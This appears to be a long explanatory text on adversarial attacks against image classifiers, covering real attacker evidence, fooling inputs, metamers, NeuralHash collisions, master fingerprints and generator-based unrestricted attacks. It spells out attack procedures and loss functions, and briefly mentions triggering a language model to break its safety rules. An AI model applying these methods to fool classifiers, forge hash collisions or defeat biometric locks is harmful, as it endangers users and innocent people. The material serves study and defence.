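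The best-known example is a stop sign altered so that self-driving cars fail to recognise it. An attacker who wants cars to crash has no reason to keep the alteration small. The alterations in a well-known experiment by Ivan Evtimov and colleagues were far from subtle, but even they took more effort and expertise than putting a bag over the sign or knocking it down. Knocking the sign down also works against every model, in any light and from any angle, whereas a designed pattern may not work on the particular model in the car. Song and colleagues suggested that an attacker could replace the sign with one in a different font or size that people would still read as a stop sign. This gives the attacker more freedom than altering the existing sign, but it is still more work than using a bag.

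A self-driving car has to cope with signs that have blown over, junctions that lack the sign they should have, and pedestrians wearing T-shirts with road signs printed on them, so its control system cannot rely on perfect sign recognition. If a defence against tiny changes makes the car worse at recognising ordinary stop signs, it may make the car less safe.

Other examples fail for similar reasons:

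- **Number plates.** A driver could alter a plate so that a traffic camera misreads it, but people can review the photographs and anyone wrongly fined can appeal. A spray or a retractable cover that hides the plate works against both the camera and the reviewer.
- **Cheques.** A forger could make a bank's software read a larger amount than the cheque shows. The bank will reverse the payment sooner if a clerk sees that the picture and the amount disagree, so a traditional forgery may work better.
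- **Face recognition at a checkpoint.** Patterned glasses might make a camera take the wearer for an authorised person. If guards are present, the attacker would do better with a prosthetic disguise that fools them as well.

### What can be said for small changes?

Stealth can still be useful to an attacker who does not need it. An unnoticed alteration to a road sign could mislead cars for much longer than a fallen sign, which a road crew will put back up. Gilmer and colleagues accept that subtle attacks may last longer and be easier to deny, but answer that an attacker who cannot make a subtle attack work can try an obvious one or start from a different input. A defence against small changes therefore won't stop a determined attacker, but it may push them towards attacks that people notice and repair sooner. The benefit depends on how quickly someone would notice.

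Another reply is that a norm bound makes scoring automatic, whereas no known function can decide whether a change has preserved an image's content. Some of the best automatic measures of similarity use neural networks, so they may have the same weaknesses as the models under test. As a partial substitute, Gilmer and colleagues proposed collecting several families of changes that clearly preserve content, leaving some out of training, and testing the model on the families left out. This measures how well a model handles changes its designers did not prepare for, but it does not search for the most damaging change.

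Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had meant the norm ball as a toy problem and hoped that a solution would carry over to other attacks. By 2018 the results were discouraging. Gilmer and colleagues tested the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues against an attacker who could change only pixels more than two steps from the ink, but by any amount. The digits stayed readable, and the network's accuracy fell to 0%. In a second test, the attacker knew nothing about the network and drew a line at a random angle across the digit. For half of the digits, the network made a mistake within about six attempts.

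Goodfellow added that studying small changes can also be worthwhile as basic research into how deep networks fail, and that it might later benefit security. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) are much more sceptical about the practical need for robust models, but they acknowledge in the abstract of the published 2025 version that "lab" threat models have their own value.

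### What do real attackers do?

Gilmer and colleagues argued mainly from plausible scenarios. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for evidence, starting with the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held over 1,600 reports of AI failures. A search for "evasion" returned two results, and one for "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

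The researchers then looked at a security company whose software uses image classifiers to recognise phishing pages, which imitate a real company's website to steal passwords. In July 2022 the software checked hundreds of thousands of pages imitating the 40 most common targets, and gave uncertain results for 9,174 of them. Two of the researchers looked through about 4,600 of these to find 100 that could be adversarial examples. The rest were simply unlike the training data, for instance because the real company had a new logo.

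The 100 pages used simple tricks, often several at once. Attackers changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23 and used cropping on 20, while 16 pages left out the company's name. Others stretched the logo, put patterns behind it or misspelled words such as "password". Phishers have used such methods for decades to stop software from reading the text in a picture. The pages did not need to closely copy anything, as long as a hurried visitor would still type in a password.

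Apruzzese and colleagues point out that they cannot prove how attackers made these pages, because a blurred logo could in principle come from an optimisation program. A more important limitation is that the sample contains only pages about which the detector was unsure. An attacker using optimisation well would try to make the detector confident that a page was harmless, and pages that succeeded would never have reached the analysts. The study is therefore good evidence that simple tricks are common and sometimes work, but weaker evidence that sophisticated attacks are absent.

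Real systems also make the standard attacks harder. Facebook's spam detection has four layers, according to Apruzzese and colleagues. The first three check for automated activity, fake or stolen accounts, and unusual behaviour, in that order, and only the fourth examines the content of a post. A blocked spammer usually cannot tell which layer caught them. A query-heavy attack such as Square Attack would probably fail at the first layer, before the attacker learned anything about the image classifier.

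A competition in 2021 gave attackers much easier conditions. Contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that they looked the same in a browser but received a low score from seven detectors, and they could send unlimited queries. Four teams succeeded on every page against every detector. The winners used only 320 queries, compared with 9,982 for the fourth-placed team, which probably relied on automation. But the number of queries doesn't measure how much effort an attack takes. The winners were two specialists who finished on the last of 42 days, while the third-placed contestant worked alone, used 608 queries and finished on day 12. The 42 days overstate the winners' effort, because they deliberately waited to see how others did. The winners had first planned to copy the detectors and attack the copies, but that would have taken too many queries, so they relied on their knowledge of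 how web pages work.

Attackers often avoid the model altogether because other methods are easier. Someone who wants to change a patient's diagnosis could tamper with a medical scan so that a classifier misreads it, but Raff and colleagues note that altering the written record would be much easier. A malware author can buy or download a "packer", which scrambles a program's contents, instead of designing an attack on a classifier. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, as saying that computing an adversarial example takes few resources compared with building a tool whose attacks are varied enough to share no obvious pattern.

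Raff and colleagues also reviewed eight supposedly real-world attacks and found that many had happened only in academic tests or lacked a plausible motive. In one of the more convincing cases, researchers found the list that the antivirus product Cylance used to recognise trusted software and added strings from that list to malicious files, which Cylance then accepted as harmless. This is essentially the same trick as adding harmless words to spam. The additions could be large, as long as the malware still worked.

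How often attackers turn up determines whether robustness is worth its cost in accuracy. Raff and colleagues compare an ordinary model of accuracy A with a robust one that is less accurate by z, when a share p of all inputs are attacks. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, and that the robust one makes mistakes on attacks no more often than on other inputs. If all errors cost the same, the two models break even when

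> z = p · A

With A = 95% and p = 1%, the robust model can give up at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. A loss of 7.6 points, Bunzel's average for models of similar design on CIFAR-10, would be worthwhile only if about 8% of inputs were attacks. Gilmer and colleagues found a similar figure in results by Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, where one defended model was preferable to an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

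The result changes a great deal if attacks cost more than ordinary errors. Raff and colleagues give the example of a loan approved by mistake. An ordinary borrower may repay it, or a court may make them, but a fraudster will have moved the money out of reach. If an attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, the same 1% rate of attacks would justify giving up about 8.7 points. The case against robust models therefore depends on attacks being rare and not too expensive. The formula does not yet include the extra cost of training.

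More recent papers have refined the argument but added little evidence about incidents. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) responds to the objection that real attackers do not compute gradients by arguing that they could try random changes and keep whichever works best. This is still a search, so evidence that nobody uses gradients would not show that attackers only guess. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) concerns software that detects intruders on a computer network. Outsiders normally cannot see such a model's gradients or send it queries, and the features it measures constrain one another, so an attacker cannot change each one freely. The paper considers simple changes made without any knowledge of the model to be the most practical attack. It still relies on earlier work by Apruzzese for the claim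 that no known intruder has used gradients.

### What does "unrestricted" mean?

A spammer has almost complete freedom over the message, but many attacks that researchers call unrestricted give the attacker much less. Song and colleagues use the broad definition, which includes all norm-bounded examples. In terms of the five grades, it requires a non-suspicious input with a clear class.

Much later work starts from an existing photograph and drops only the limit on pixel distance. *SCOOTER* makes this usage precise in its narrow definition, where the attacker transforms the original in a way that no ℓp norm on the pixels describes. The change counts as imperceptible if people, on average, rate the result as no more modified than the original images, within a small tolerance.

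"Imperceptible" therefore has a weaker meaning in *SCOOTER* than in the first of Gilmer and colleagues' grades. If an attacker changes a wall in the background of a photograph from white to green, the pixel distance could be enormous. Anyone who saw the two versions side by side would notice the change, but someone who saw only the green wall might have no reason to suspect anything. *SCOOTER* also accepts attacks that bound the norm of a change in a generative model's compressed representation of an image, rather than in its pixels.

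A defence that withstands recoloured photographs has passed a test against attackers who need an original to edit, but it may still fail against an attacker who composes a new image.

Fooling inputs can fall outside both definitions, because both require a correct label. No digit is the right label for random static, so a classifier that must choose one of ten digits cannot be correct, and there is no human label to compare its answer with. But some tasks have a right answer for every input. A phone's face lock has to detect whether its owner is present, and for static the answer is no, so unlocking is an error. Similarly, if a safety rule forbids a language model to give certain instructions, giving them is an error whether the text that triggers them is readable or gibberish.

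## How is an input found that produces a chosen output, whatever it looks like?

A thief with a stolen phone may hold up anything to its camera, but they still have to find something that unlocks it. With white-box access, an attacker can choose a target output t and use the gradient to reduce the loss L(f(x), t). The search works like this:

1. Start from random noise or a nearly blank image.
2. Compute the model's output and the loss.
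3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and move the input a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.
4. If the input has to be a valid picture, bring any value outside the allowed range back inside it.
5. Repeat until the model gives the target a high enough probability, or until the attacker runs out of steps.

The attack is projected gradient descent without the requirement that the input stay within a fixed distance of an original. The attacker also lowers the loss for the chosen output instead of raising the loss for the correct label.

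In the two-feature model, whose logit is 2a − b − 1, the logit always rises fastest in the direction (2, −1). An attacker who starts at (0, 0) and wants p = 0.99 moves in a straight line to about (2.24, −1.12). An attacker who starts at (−3, 4) ends at about (3.24, 0.88). Both points give the same output, so the starting point affects only which solution the attacker finds. The search never moves in the direction (1, 2), which doesn't change the logit, so the starting point's component in that direction stays the same. This is also true of larger linear models and roughly true of deep networks, which helps explain why a search that starts from static often ends with an input that still looks like static.

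An attacker needs little extra effort to reach very high confidence. With two classes, a probability of 99% requires a logit of 4.6 and 99.99% requires a logit of 9.2, so doubling the logit cuts the probability of the other class a hundredfold.

### Gradient search and evolution

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) tried both gradient search and a search that needs no gradient. They attacked LeNet, which misclassified 0.94% of MNIST digits, and AlexNet, an ImageNet network with an error rate of 42.6%. The gradient search on AlexNet started from the average ImageNet picture with a little noise added, and stopped when the network gave the chosen class a probability of 99.99%. People could not recognise most of the results. When the researchers added a penalty that shrank the pixel values at each step, the images became more recognisable and the average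 confidence was still 98.6%.

Their other method imitates evolution. The program keeps the best image so far for each class. It repeatedly picks one of these images, alters it at random and runs the result through the network. If the network gives the new image a higher probability for any class than it gave that class's current best, the new image replaces the old one. This method needs only the network's output probabilities, so it works with black-box access, but it uses a great many queries.

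The researchers represented the images in two ways. In the first, the program stored every pixel separately, began with random values and altered some of them in each round. In the second, it evolved a small formula that turns a pixel's position into a colour, which tends to produce symmetrical or repeating patterns. Visitors to a website called PicBreeder had already used such formulas to breed pictures that both people and AlexNet could recognise. Nguyen and colleagues had hoped that their program would produce recognisable pictures too, but most of its images were unrecognisable:

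| Images | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, separate pixels | 200 | 99.99% |
| MNIST, patterns | 200 | 99.99% |
| ImageNet, separate pixels | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| ImageNet, patterns | 5,000 | 88.11% |
| Real ImageNet photographs that AlexNet classified correctly | – | 86.7% |

Evolving separate pixels worked poorly on ImageNet overall, but it produced images that the network assigned to 45 of the 1,000 classes with at least 99% confidence. The patterns usually contained something typical of the class. The "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the "baseball" had red stitching on a white background. Many patterns repeated the same element. When the researchers removed some of the copies, the network's confidence often fell slightly, so the repetition had raised the score even though no real photograph would contain it.

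Confidence was lowest for dogs and cats, which make up many of the ImageNet classes. The network may have learned these animals better because it saw more pictures of them. Or an image with the features of one breed may also raise the scores of similar breeds, so that no single breed receives a high probability. In that case the network could still be confident that the pattern was a dog.

An attacker without access to the target model might evolve images on a surrogate model instead. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with two networks of the same design but different random starting parameters. On ImageNet, the second network gave about 64% of the images the same label as the first, but both networks had at least 99% confidence in only 6% of cases. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different designs, gave the same label to about a fifth of the images, which could be enough for an attacker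 who can try several. Averaging the outputs of three networks did not prevent the attack either. After 4,000 generations, the program had found images for 231 classes, each with an average confidence of at least 90%.

The researchers also tried adding the fooling images to the training data as a separate class. This failed on MNIST, where the median confidence was still 99.15% after 15 rounds of evolving new images and retraining. On ImageNet, one round reduced the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%, but the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable PicBreeder pictures in the fooling class. It had learned to detect the style of the generated patterns rather than the absence of an object, and the test used new images in the same style.

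### One step from random noise

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such long searches were unnecessary, at least on small data sets. When they tested a deep network trained on MNIST with random noise, it gave some digit a probability above one half for 98.35% of the samples, with an average confidence of 92.8% in those cases. This happened partly because the network had to divide a total probability of 1 among ten digits. When the researchers replaced this final stage with ten separate yes-or-no outputs, that share fell to 68%.

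The noise values came from a standard normal distribution, and about two thirds of them lie outside the range from 0 to 1 that the paper uses for MNIST pixels. No camera could record such an image, so the MNIST result applies most directly to an attacker who can send numbers straight to the model.

Noise alone rarely produces the class an attacker wants. A CIFAR-10 network made a confident mistake on 93.4% of noise samples, but about half of those mistakes were "frog" and none were "airplane", "automobile", "horse", "ship" or "truck". To get a chosen class, Goodfellow and colleagues took a single step from the noise in the direction that raised that class's probability. If the step failed, they could draw new noise and try again.

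Averaged over the ten classes, one step succeeded 75.3% of the time. It always worked for frogs and trucks. Airplanes were the hardest class, at 24.7%, so an attacker would need about four attempts on average. Success meant at least 50% confidence, a much easier goal than 99.99%. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that the method might work less well with more classes, because a step towards one class can accidentally raise the score of another. Their results show that a long search is unnecessary for CIFAR-10, but they did not test the method on ImageNet.

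Training on noise only partly solved the problem. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network that made no errors on random noise and remained just as accurate on real digits, but one gradient step from the noise could still fool it. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, 2018) likewise found that networks trained on noise images still made confident predictions close to such images. Random samples rarely include the most damaging points, which are easier to find by following the gradient.

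### Why are there so many such inputs?

A CIFAR-10 classifier turns 3,072 numbers into ten logits. Suppose it is linear, so that each logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. The ten sets of weights span at most ten dimensions, which leaves at least 3,072 − 10 = 3,062 independent directions in which an attacker can change the picture without changing any logit. The attacker can combine these directions freely, as long as the pixel values stay within range. Adding the same amount to all ten logits doesn't change the probabilities either, so at least 3,063 independent directions leave the probabilities unchanged.

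Many deep networks are linear only in pieces. A ReLU network has units that output zero when their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. As long as no unit switches between these two states, every logit is a linear function of the pixels, and the same count applies. When a unit does switch, the directions that leave the logits unchanged may change, but there are still at least 3,062 of them. Consistent with this, Salvatore and colleagues found that the inputs an ordinary CIFAR-10 network confidently assigns to one class extend in about 3,060 dimensions.

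The count does not show that anything is wrong with a classifier, because any model that reduces a picture to ten numbers has to discard most differences between pictures. A good one discards changes in lighting and position. The count is also the same for a robust network as for an ordinary one. There is a problem only if the network discards differences that matter to people.

Ordinary training does little to prevent confident errors on unrecognizable images. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a classifier learns boundaries that divide the whole input space into classes. The region it assigns to lions can be vastly larger than the part that contains photographs of lions. An image deep inside that region, far from any boundary, can look nothing like a lion and still be classified as one with extremely high confidence.

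Hein and colleagues proved the stronger result that, for almost any input x to a ReLU network, the probability of one class approaches 100% as x is multiplied by a growing number α. The network has finitely many linear pieces, so once α is large enough, the scaled input stays within one of them and the gaps between the logits grow linearly with α. If there are two classes and the gap between their logits is 2α − 3, for example, the leading class has a probability of 73% at α = 2 and 99.9% at α = 5. The result holds for any number of classes.

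The theorem requires that no two classes have identical weights in the outer piece, which is almost certainly true of a normally trained network. Rejecting low-confidence predictions will not remove these inputs, because the network classifies them with high confidence. But the theorem only guarantees that some class will reach high confidence, so an attacker with a particular target may still have to search for a suitable direction.

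The theorem also does not directly apply to ordinary pictures, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge, because pixel values cannot grow without limit. It applies better to models whose inputs have no fixed upper limit. For pictures, the evidence that models make confident predictions about meaningless inputs comes from experiments such as those of Nguyen and colleagues.

Some kinds of model avoid high confidence far from the training data. Hein and colleagues also proved that networks built from radial basis functions, which respond only near particular points, give all classes almost equal probabilities there. Goodfellow and colleagues found that such a network made no errors in their noise test, but that these networks generalise poorly, and they had difficulty training deeper versions. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*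 (2023) describes another approach, which adds an extra class that provably dominates far from the data.

### Matching every output at once

An attacker can also search for an input that gives exactly the same logits as some other picture, which is a stricter goal than a high probability for one class. Different inputs that produce the same response are called metamers, a term from colour vision research, where physically different lights can look identical.

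Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, built a network that makes metamers without search. The network turns a picture into a list of as many numbers as the picture has pixel values. It loses no information, so it can also turn the list back into the picture. The first few numbers are the logits, one per class, and the classifier ignores the rest. For a 784-pixel image of a digit and ten possible classes, it would use 10 numbers and ignore 774.

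To make a metamer, the researchers took the logits from one picture and the ignored numbers from another, and ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second picture, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities as the first for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The network was a reasonable classifier, with an error rate of 29.5%, compared with 30.4% for ResNet18, a standard design. The researchers found the same failure in ResNet152, an ordinary network that cannot run backwards, by using gradients to match the logits approximately.

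Jacobsen and colleagues showed these results as example images, and in the main experiments they did not measure how people labelled them. A metamer whose content is as clear as in their examples is also an unrestricted adversarial example. If it looks like a cat but has the logits of a dog photograph, it shows excessive sensitivity relative to a cat photograph, because the network classifies the two differently even though both look like cats. It also shows excessive invariance relative to the dog photograph, because the network classifies them the same way despite their different content. Unlike the altered digits of Tramèr and colleagues, it can be any distance from either photograph.

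Jacobsen and colleagues traced the problem partly to the cross-entropy loss. Once a few features predict the label well, using the rest barely lowers the loss. They tested this by adding to each training digit a single pixel whose position revealed the label. An ordinary network made no errors on digits with the extra pixel, but misclassified 73.8% when the researchers removed it.

They then changed the training loss so that the ignored numbers would carry as little information about the label as possible. In the single-pixel test, this reduced the error rate of their invertible network from 57.1% to 34.7%, though the remaining errors show that the network still relied heavily on the added pixel. On ordinary digits, changing the ignored numbers now altered the style of the handwriting but no longer turned one digit into another.

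### Can people recognise a metamer?

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, tested this with volunteers. A deep network processes a picture in successive stages, each producing a list of numbers called activations. The researchers recorded the activations of a natural photograph at one stage. They then started from white noise and used the gradient to adjust it until it produced nearly the same activations. The resulting image is called a metamer of the photograph. A match at one stage carries through to all later stages, so the network gives the metamer and the photograph the same label.

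The researchers kept a metamer only if the network gave it the same label as the photograph and its activations matched the photograph's far more closely than the activations of two randomly chosen pictures match each other. Participants saw each image briefly and then chose one of 16 categories, such as "dog" or "chair", so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. The first experiment had 22 participants and used five networks. The second had 21 participants and used five networks trained on larger data sets.

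People could recognise metamers from the early stages, which closely resembled the original photographs. Their accuracy on metamers from the last stages was close to chance, while the networks recognised those metamers as well as they recognised the photographs. Many of these late metamers looked like noise, and people's wrong answers followed no reliable pattern. An experiment on speech gave a similar result. Twenty listeners tried to identify words from a list of 793 and did much worse on metamers from late stages of two speech-recognition networks.

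These metamers look so different from those of Jacobsen and colleagues because the two groups made them differently. Jacobsen and colleagues took the information the network ignores from a second photograph, so their images showed that photograph's content. Feather and colleagues started from noise and constrained only the network's late activations, so little in the search pushed the image towards a recognisable object. Their experiment shows that matching those activations is not enough to make a picture recognisable, but not every image that matches them looks like noise, since the original photograph has them too.

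Adversarial training made the metamers easier to recognise, although people still found those from late stages harder to recognise than natural photographs. Training with random changes of the same size did not have this effect. Across 26 networks, resistance to small changes (robust accuracy) had a correlation of 0.73 with how recognisable the metamers were, but this mostly reflected the difference between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was only 0.31 and not statistically significant. Something about adversarial training seems to help, but higher robust accuracy does not reliably mean more recognisable metamers.

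Other networks also failed to recognise most late-stage metamers from ordinary networks. The metamers that other networks could recognise tended to be the ones that people could recognise. Each network therefore seems to be insensitive to some differences that people and other networks detect. This makes attacks through a surrogate model harder, because an input that matches the surrogate's activations may not fool the target.

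The search method also affects which inputs are found. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) compared metamers with images from a gradient-free search for inputs that a network responds to similarly. For the late layers of ordinary networks, other networks classified the images from the gradient-free search far more accurately than the metamers, even though the metamers were closer to the original pictures. Feather and colleagues had cautioned that their search might not sample a network's metamers evenly.

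Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, tried to remove the peculiarities of individual networks by matching several at once. Their program started from nearly uniform grey and switched to a different network every few steps, for 40,000 steps in total. Averaged over the networks that judged them, 41.9% of the late-stage metamers received the intended label, compared with less than 20% in most earlier experiments. The judges were other classifiers, not people, so these scores measure how well the metamers transfer between networks and are only indirect evidence of what a person would recognise.

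In the same experiments, Lukas and colleagues normally set the norm bound ε to 10,000, which is effectively no limit for a picture. When they reduced it to 8/255, the usual ℓ∞ limit for CIFAR-10, the metamers became much less effective and other networks often misclassified them. A perturbation of 8/255 is often enough to change how a picture is classified, but matching a whole layer of activations can require a much larger one.

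### When a match is all the attacker needs

Some systems only compare inputs. A perceptual hash is a short code computed from a picture, designed so that similar pictures receive similar codes. Platforms can use these codes to find copies of banned pictures without storing the pictures. To cause a false alarm, an attacker needs a harmless picture with the same code as a banned one. Such a match is called a collision.

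In 2021 Apple announced NeuralHash, a system for detecting known child sexual abuse material on users' devices before upload to iCloud. It shrinks each picture to 360 × 360 pixels, or 388,800 colour values, which a neural network reduces to 128 features. The system then turns the features into a 96-bit code, in which each bit records which side of a boundary the features lie on. There are about 8 × 10²⁸ possible codes, so two unrelated pictures should almost never share one by accident. But there are far more possible pictures than codes, so a great many pictures must share codes, and an attacker who has the network can use its gradient to find them.

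Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues tested this in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021), using the network and boundaries they had extracted from a Mac. They used 20,580 photographs of dogs as a stand-in for the banned pictures and tried to alter 10,000 unrelated photographs so that each had the same code as one of the dog photographs. They succeeded for 90.81% of the unrelated photographs, after an average of 1,190 gradient steps.

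For each photograph, the researchers picked the dog whose code was already closest, so the 90.81% does not measure how often an attacker could reach one particular code. They also started from real photographs and penalised visible changes, although the comparison does not require a picture to resemble an original. Penalising visible changes makes sense if the attacker wants someone to keep the picture on their phone without suspecting anything. The largest change to any colour value still averaged about 16% of the full range, five times the usual CIFAR-10 limit, and some of the pictures had conspicuous patches of colour.

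Struppek and colleagues warn that attackers could use such pictures to implicate innocent people or overwhelm the system with false alarms. A reviewer would see nothing illegal in a flagged picture, but reviewing thousands would take a lot of time. An attacker would also need codes from the real database, which Apple stored on devices only in encrypted form.

Fingerprint and face locks also compare an input with stored data, but they accept any input that is similar enough, which helps an attacker. Suppose a fingerprint reader wrongly accepts one comparison in 1,000, stores 12 partial prints of its owner's fingers and allows five attempts. A stranger then gets 60 comparisons and, if these are independent, has about a 6% chance of being let in. Nguyen and colleagues suggested in 2014 that an attacker might also fool a biometric lock with noise in place of a face, fingerprint or voice, and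 that people nearby might not realise.

An attacker can try to improve on these odds by designing a print that matches as many people as possible. In 2018, Philip Bontrager and colleagues presented synthetic prints of this kind, called DeepMasterPrints. They used an evolutionary search, which needs only the matcher's results and no gradients. The search adjusted the inputs of a neural network trained to generate fingerprint images, not the pixels themselves, so the results looked like fingerprints rather than static.

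## How is a new input made that fools the model but not a person?

The method behind DeepMasterPrints searches over the inputs of a generative network instead of over pixels. It can also make pictures that people can label easily but a classifier labels wrongly. If the network is good, every candidate is likely to look real, and the attacker keeps those the target misclassifies.

### Searching a generator instead of the pixels

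A generator is a network g that turns a list of random numbers z, called a latent vector, into a picture. The set of all possible latent vectors is the latent space. A conditional generator also takes a label y. For handwritten digits, g(z, 3) should look like a 3 for any z, while z controls details such as slant and thickness. There is no original picture to supply a correct label, but y is a good guess at what people will see.

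For example, the two-feature model predicts class 1 when 2a − b is greater than 1, while the true label is 1 only when a is greater than 0.5. Suppose a generator for class 0 takes two numbers between 0 and 1 and returns a = 0.4z₁ and b = 2z₂ − 1. Since a never exceeds 0.4, every point it produces has the true label 0. At z = (0.5, 0.5), the point is (0.2, 0), the logit is −0.6, and the model correctly predicts class 0. The logit rises as z₁ increases and z₂ decreases. At z = (1, 0), the point is (0.4, −1), the logit is 0.8, and the model wrongly gives class 1 a probability of 0.69. The search can't return a point such as (1000, 1994.405), because the generator keeps a between 0 and 0.4 and b between −1 and 1.

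Song and colleagues used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains two networks together. The discriminator learns to tell real pictures from generated ones, and the generator learns to make pictures that the discriminator classifies as real. The version they used, AC-GAN, adds a classifier that learns the labels of real and generated pictures, which trains the generator to make pictures that match the label it receives. With an ideal generator g, an attacker could in principle list every unrestricted adversarial example for a target classifier f by finding all noise vectors z and labels y for which f(g(z, y)) differs from y.

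### The three terms of the loss

For a targeted attack, the attacker picks a source label, which people should see, and a target label, which the classifier should give. They draw a random latent vector z⁰ and then use gradients to find a z that minimises

> ℒ = ℒ₀ + λ₁ℒ₁ + λ₂ℒ₂

where λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the second and third terms count. The term that makes the classifier fail is

> ℒ₀ = −log f(target | g(z, source))

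The loss falls as the classifier becomes more confident in the wrong label. A probability of 1% for that label gives a loss of 4.6, and a probability of 90% gives about 0.1. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss back through the classifier and then the generator to the generator's input, z, which requires white-box access to the classifier.

The next term keeps the search near its starting point:

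> ℒ₁ = average over i of max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0)

If a number in the latent vector starts at 0.3 and ε is 0.1, it can move anywhere between 0.2 and 0.4 without penalty, while moving it to 0.6 adds a penalty of 0.2 before averaging. This term makes different starting points lead to different pictures, whereas without it every search for a given class might end at the same one. Here ε sets only a soft limit on how far the latent vector moves, so the pixels may still change a great deal.

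The last term protects the label that people should see:

> ℒ₂ = −log c(source | g(z, source))

Here c is the GAN's own classifier, and the term is small when c still assigns the input to the source class. The term helps only if c and the target model make different mistakes, which Song and colleagues assumed was roughly true.

An untargeted attack replaces ℒ₀ with a term that rewards any wrong label. Another version of the method also adds a small adjustable change to every pixel of the generated picture. If the "generator" in this version just returns stored test pictures, the method becomes a norm-bounded attack much like PGD. The same formula therefore covers both kinds of attack, which differ mainly in where the picture comes from.

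Because a generator sometimes produces a picture of the wrong thing, Song and colleagues had five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, label each picture, and took the majority vote. Workers could answer "N/A" if a picture did not look legitimate or belonged to no class. In a trial on ordinary MNIST digits, 99.6% of the majority votes matched the correct label.

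### Generated digits against certified classifiers

Song and colleagues attacked two MNIST classifiers with mathematical guarantees, one by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang and the other by Kolter and Wong. For each classifier they generated 1,000 misclassified pictures of each digit, using untargeted attacks without the added pixel changes.

| Classifier | Highest possible success of norm-bounded attacks, ε = 0.1 | Generated pictures that people gave the intended label | Lowest result for one digit |
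|---|---|---|---|
| Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang | 35.0% | 86.6% | 48.3% (the digit 1) |
| Kolter and Wong | 5.8% | 88.8% | 57.3% (the digit 1) |

These results are consistent with the guarantees, which cover only changes of up to 0.1 per pixel to a particular set of digits. The generated digits were not made by such changes. Song and colleagues wrote that their attack did not break the defences, because it used a different threat model.

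The two percentages for each classifier also measure different things. The 5.8% is an upper limit on the share of original digits that a norm-bounded attacker can turn into errors. The 88.8% comes only from generated pictures that the classifier had already misclassified, and is the share of them that people gave the intended label. It is therefore not the rate at which the classifier fails on new digits. Still, thousands of clear digits fooled each certified classifier in the experiment.

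A norm-bounded attacker could reach similar success rates with a larger ε, but the changes would be easier to see. Song and colleagues raised PGD's ε to 0.31 against the first classifier and got a success rate of 86.0%. They showed people an attack picture next to a real digit and asked which one was artificial. People picked out the PGD picture 92.9% of the time and the generated digit 76.8% of the time. Against the second classifier, the figures were 87.6% and 78.2%. The generated digits looked more realistic, but people still identified them much more often than the 50% expected from guessing.

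Adversarial training did not stop the attack either. In targeted attacks on three adversarially trained networks, people gave the intended label to 85.2% of the pictures for MNIST, 84.2% for SVHN (photographed house numbers) and 91.1% for CelebA (faces, which the classifier sorted into female and male). The generator had an advantage because Song and colleagues trained it on all the data, including the test images, while the classifiers learned only from the training images.

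The generated images were much less effective against other models. Song and colleagues tested five other classifiers on the valid digits that had fooled Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, and these classifiers labelled between 77.1% and 95.1% of them correctly. Adding pixel changes of up to 0.3 helped the attack, and Kolter and Wong's classifier then labelled 63.0% correctly, compared with 98.2% of ordinary digits. Most of the generated digits seem to have exploited weaknesses specific to the attacked network.

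### A generator that adapts to its target

Song and colleagues left the generator fixed and ran a new search for each picture. In *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, Isaac Dunn and colleagues instead retrained the generator against a particular classifier. Most of the work happens once, during this retraining, so the attacker can then generate new examples without a separate search for each one. Dunn's team measured a speedup of 400 to 2,000 times over earlier methods.

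Their training aims to produce pictures that look real and that the target misclassifies. For an untargeted attack, the misclassification loss is the classifier's score for the intended label minus its highest score for any other label, so it becomes negative once the classifier is wrong.

Simply adding the two losses worked badly. As training went on, the gradients of the two losses came to point in nearly opposite directions, so that a step towards fooling the classifier was a step away from realism. Dunn and colleagues made three changes:

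- They trained the generator on realism alone before introducing the attack, so that it started from realistic pictures. The two gradients then conflicted much less.
- They combined the losses so that the reward for fooling the classifier shrinks once a picture already does so. Otherwise the generator would keep making the error more extreme at the expense of realism.
- They applied the combined loss only in a random share of the training steps and used the realism loss alone in the rest. Raising this share, which they call the attack rate, makes more pictures fool the classifier but makes them less realistic.

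The method was tested on an MNIST classifier by Wong and Kolter that is provably robust to small changes. People gave the intended label to 80% of the pictures that fooled the classifier. Without the retraining, far fewer of the generator's pictures fooled it, and people gave the intended label to only 66% of those that did. In another test, people tried to pick the generated picture out of a set of ten and failed about half the time. They would have failed 90% of the time if it had been indistinguishable from the others.

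The researchers also checked that the generator was not simply making small changes to training digits. They took ten generated digits that looked similar to the training set and measured the ℓ∞ distance from each to its closest training image. The smallest was 0.838, more than eight times the limit of about 0.1 typical for norm-bounded attacks on MNIST.

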